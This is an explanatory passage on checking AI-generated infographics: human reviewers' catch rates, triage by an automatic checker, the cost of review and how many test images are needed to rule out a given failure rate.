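Factories have measured inspectors' performance for about a century. See, Drury and colleagues report in *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* that most inspection tasks are complex and typically have error rates of 20% to 30%. Inspectors miss defects much more often than they report ones that aren't there. Studies of tests that use dye to reveal surface cracks have found detection rates of only about 50%. See and colleagues add that engineers too often design inspection procedures assuming inspectors will be 100% accurate.

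It is therefore reasonable to assume, for an example, that a reviewer catches 80% of failing images, though nobody appears to have measured the rate for generated infographics. The rate will depend on how the reviewer works. People are worse at searching for defects than at any other part of inspection, so a reviewer may catch more by going through a checklist with the source data alongside than by looking the image over for anything odd.

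The catch rate may also fall as image models improve and errors become rarer, because people searching for something rare decide more readily that it isn't there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which radiologists and airport screeners missed rare targets in much the same way as novices. It also describes a possible countermeasure, in which searchers had short sessions with many targets and learned after each picture whether they were right. These searchers remained more willing to report a target when targets became rare again. A publisher could similarly mix in images with known faults and tell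 reviewers which ones they missed.

These experiments mostly use simpler tasks than checking an infographic, so the exact rates may not apply to that work. But a reviewer's record from a month when half the images were wrong is a poor guide to how well they will review in a month when 1% are.

### A thousand images a month

Suppose a publisher generates 1,000 infographics a month with a model whose all-pass rate is 49%. Of these, 490 are fully correct and 510 have at least one fault. With no review, the publisher releases all 510. A reviewer who looks at every image and catches 80% of the failing ones lets 102 through.

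The publisher could instead have an automatic checker sort the images and send only the uncertain ones to the reviewer. InfoAgent's checkers can work this way because they give each answer a confidence score. Li and colleagues used human-labelled examples to set two thresholds, and any score between them counts as "unknown". The next table shows how an invented checker might sort the publisher's images.

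| | Accepted | Uncertain | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 490 correct images | 343 | 98 | 49 |
| 510 failing images | 51 | 153 | 306 |

The reviewer sees the 251 uncertain images, catches 80% of the 153 failing ones and misses about 31. The checker wrongly accepted another 51, so about 82 failing images are released in total. The comparison assumes that the reviewer never rejects a correct image.

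| | No review | Review of every image | Review of uncertain images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images a person looks at | 0 | 1,000 | 251 |
| Failing images published | 510 | 102 | 82 |
| Correct images published | 490 | 490 | 441 |
| Failing share of what is published | 51% | 17% | 16% |

In this example, reviewing a quarter of the images gives a slightly better result than reviewing them all, but the checker discards 49 correct images. The result depends mainly on how many failing images the checker confidently accepts, since nobody reviews those. Here it accepts 10% of the failing images. If it accepted 25% and rejected correspondingly fewer, about 158 failing images would be released, many more than with full review. The two methods give equal results at about 14%. InfoAgent wrongly certified about 12% of the infographics that had a critical fault, which is too close to 14% to settle which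 method would be better.

A checker's confident mistakes are also likely to be of the same kind. If it can't detect that a bar is slightly too tall, it will accept every chart with that fault. To watch for this, the publisher can have the reviewer check a random sample of the accepted images. In the example, a sample of 50 from the 394 accepted images would include about six that fail, and the reviewer would probably find five of them.

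These figures are all based on the number of images generated, not the number needed. A publisher who needs 1,000 images would replace each rejected image with a new attempt. With full review at the same rates, the publisher would have to generate and review about 1,690 images, and about 172 of the 1,000 published would have a fault. The publisher would have to generate more if the same prompts kept failing.

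Whether review is worth its cost depends on what a published error costs. Let f be the share of images that fail, c the share of failing images that the reviewer catches, L the cost of publishing a failing image and r the cost of reviewing one image. Leaving aside the cost of corrections, review pays for itself if

f × c × L > r

Suppose a review takes five minutes. If 51% of images fail and the reviewer catches 80% of them, review is worthwhile when a published error does more harm than losing about 12 minutes of work. If only 1% fail, the error has to do more harm than losing about 10 hours of work. A wrong dosage chart would easily do that much harm, but a misplaced icon on an internal slide would not. The publisher should therefore calculate the failure rate f from only the faults that matter for the intended use, because counting harmless ones makes review look more valuable than it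 is.

At five minutes per image, review also takes 83 hours a month. See and colleagues cite a recommended limit of two hours for continuous inspection, so the work would take about 42 sessions. Hurrying reviewers to save money would probably lower the catch rate, since inspectors miss more under time pressure.

### How many images to test

The best evidence that images can be used without review is an all-pass rate measured on the publisher's own kind of task, using enough images to rule out an unacceptable failure rate. Suppose the publisher can tolerate a 1% failure rate. A model that fails 1% of the time would produce 300 correct images in a row with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if all 300 images in a test pass, the publisher can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%.

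The table shows how many images are needed for the same confidence at other failure rates, and when the test allows one or two failures.

| Failure rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

The publisher has to choose the column before starting, because anyone who keeps adding images until the result looks good will eventually approve a bad model.

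This test rules out weak models quickly. A model with an all-pass rate of 49% has an 88% chance of producing a failing image in its first three attempts. Good models can fail too. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% is good enough, but it has only a 22% chance of producing 300 correct images in a row. With a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure. If the reviewer catches only 80% of failing images, the publisher needs about 373 images with no detected failures instead of 299. A second reviewer would help, but less than if the two reviewers' errors were independent, because both will tend to miss the same subtle faults.

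The test images should come from prompts the publisher normally uses. Three hundred images from ten prompts are much weaker evidence than one image from each of 300 prompts, because a model often succeeds or fails on every attempt at the same prompt. The result applies only to the version tested. A newer version can do worse, as Nano Banana 2 did on infographics.

A failure rate of 1% may still be too high, because at 1,000 images a month it produces ten failures every month. To expect no more than one, the publisher needs a rate of 0.1% or less, which takes about 3,000 correct images in a row to demonstrate. The publisher could collect this evidence by reviewing every image for three months, then stop reviewing if none has failed.

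After that, checking a random sample of 100 images a month would give some warning if the failure rate rose. The sample would almost certainly contain a failing image at a failure rate of 5%, and would have a 63% chance of containing one at 1%.

### Harm and human error

These tests all count defects, but a defect does not always do harm. In Lee and colleagues' study, participants wrote down three to five findings after each task, for a total of 180 to 300. Only 11 were factually wrong, even though the charts averaged nearly two flaws each. Ten of those 11 came from charts with serious design problems, so the flaws did matter, but most of them caused no errors that the study could detect.

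A chart with no visible defect can also do harm. Two participants got almost identical line charts of film budgets and earnings over time, but with opposite trends. ChatGPT had plotted the yearly average in one and the yearly total in the other without explaining the choice. Either chart could pass a checklist on its lines, labels and title and still mislead its reader.

Tang and colleagues did not test whether infographics convey their message, which they say would require user studies. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in medical education, where studies of AI-generated teaching pictures mostly rate accuracy and few test whether students learn more from them. The weather communication expert Chris Gloninger thought the wind map's damage was to public trust, which a count of wrong labels would not measure.

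People make faulty images as well. *Creating clear and informative image-based figures for scientific publications* (Jambor, Antonietti and colleagues, 2021) examined photographs, microscope pictures and scans in 580 papers from leading biology journals. Two reviewers checked each paper for scale bars, explanations of labels and colours, legibility for colour-blind readers and similar criteria. Only 16% of physiology papers, 12% of cell biology papers and 2% of plant science papers met every criterion in all their image-based figures.

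Most of these faults leave a figure incomplete rather than false. But among papers that used insets, which enlarge part of a picture, about a fifth appeared to mark the wrong location for at least one. Editors and reviewers at leading journals had let these errors through.

The 2% to 16% range is not directly comparable to Nanobanana-Pro's 49%, because Jambor and colleagues used different criteria and required every image-based figure in a paper to pass, which is much harder than getting one infographic right. But their results do show that an all-or-nothing rule can make human work look poor too.

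Wang and colleagues review two 2024 studies that compared human and AI medical illustrations. Experts gave human-made pictures of eye surgery average scores of 95.6% and 97.1%, while no AI system averaged above 39%. Image models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap is probably smaller now.

*IGENBENCH* gives no score for human designers, although its prompts come from infographics that people designed. Running the same checks on the original infographics would overstate the designers' accuracy. The researchers extracted each prompt's data from the finished infographic, so a number that the designer had misread in the source would count as correct. A fair comparison would give designers the same prompts and their usual deadlines, then have reviewers check the designers' and models' images without knowing who or what made them.

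A publisher could run a small version of this test and use the result as the standard. If designers' charts are published without review and 5% of them contain a critical error, a model that stays below 5% would be no worse than the designers, and 59 correct charts in a row would be enough to show that. The publisher would still have to compare the kinds of error. A mapmaker may misspell a town's name but is unlikely to invent a town, so equal failure rates can have different consequences.
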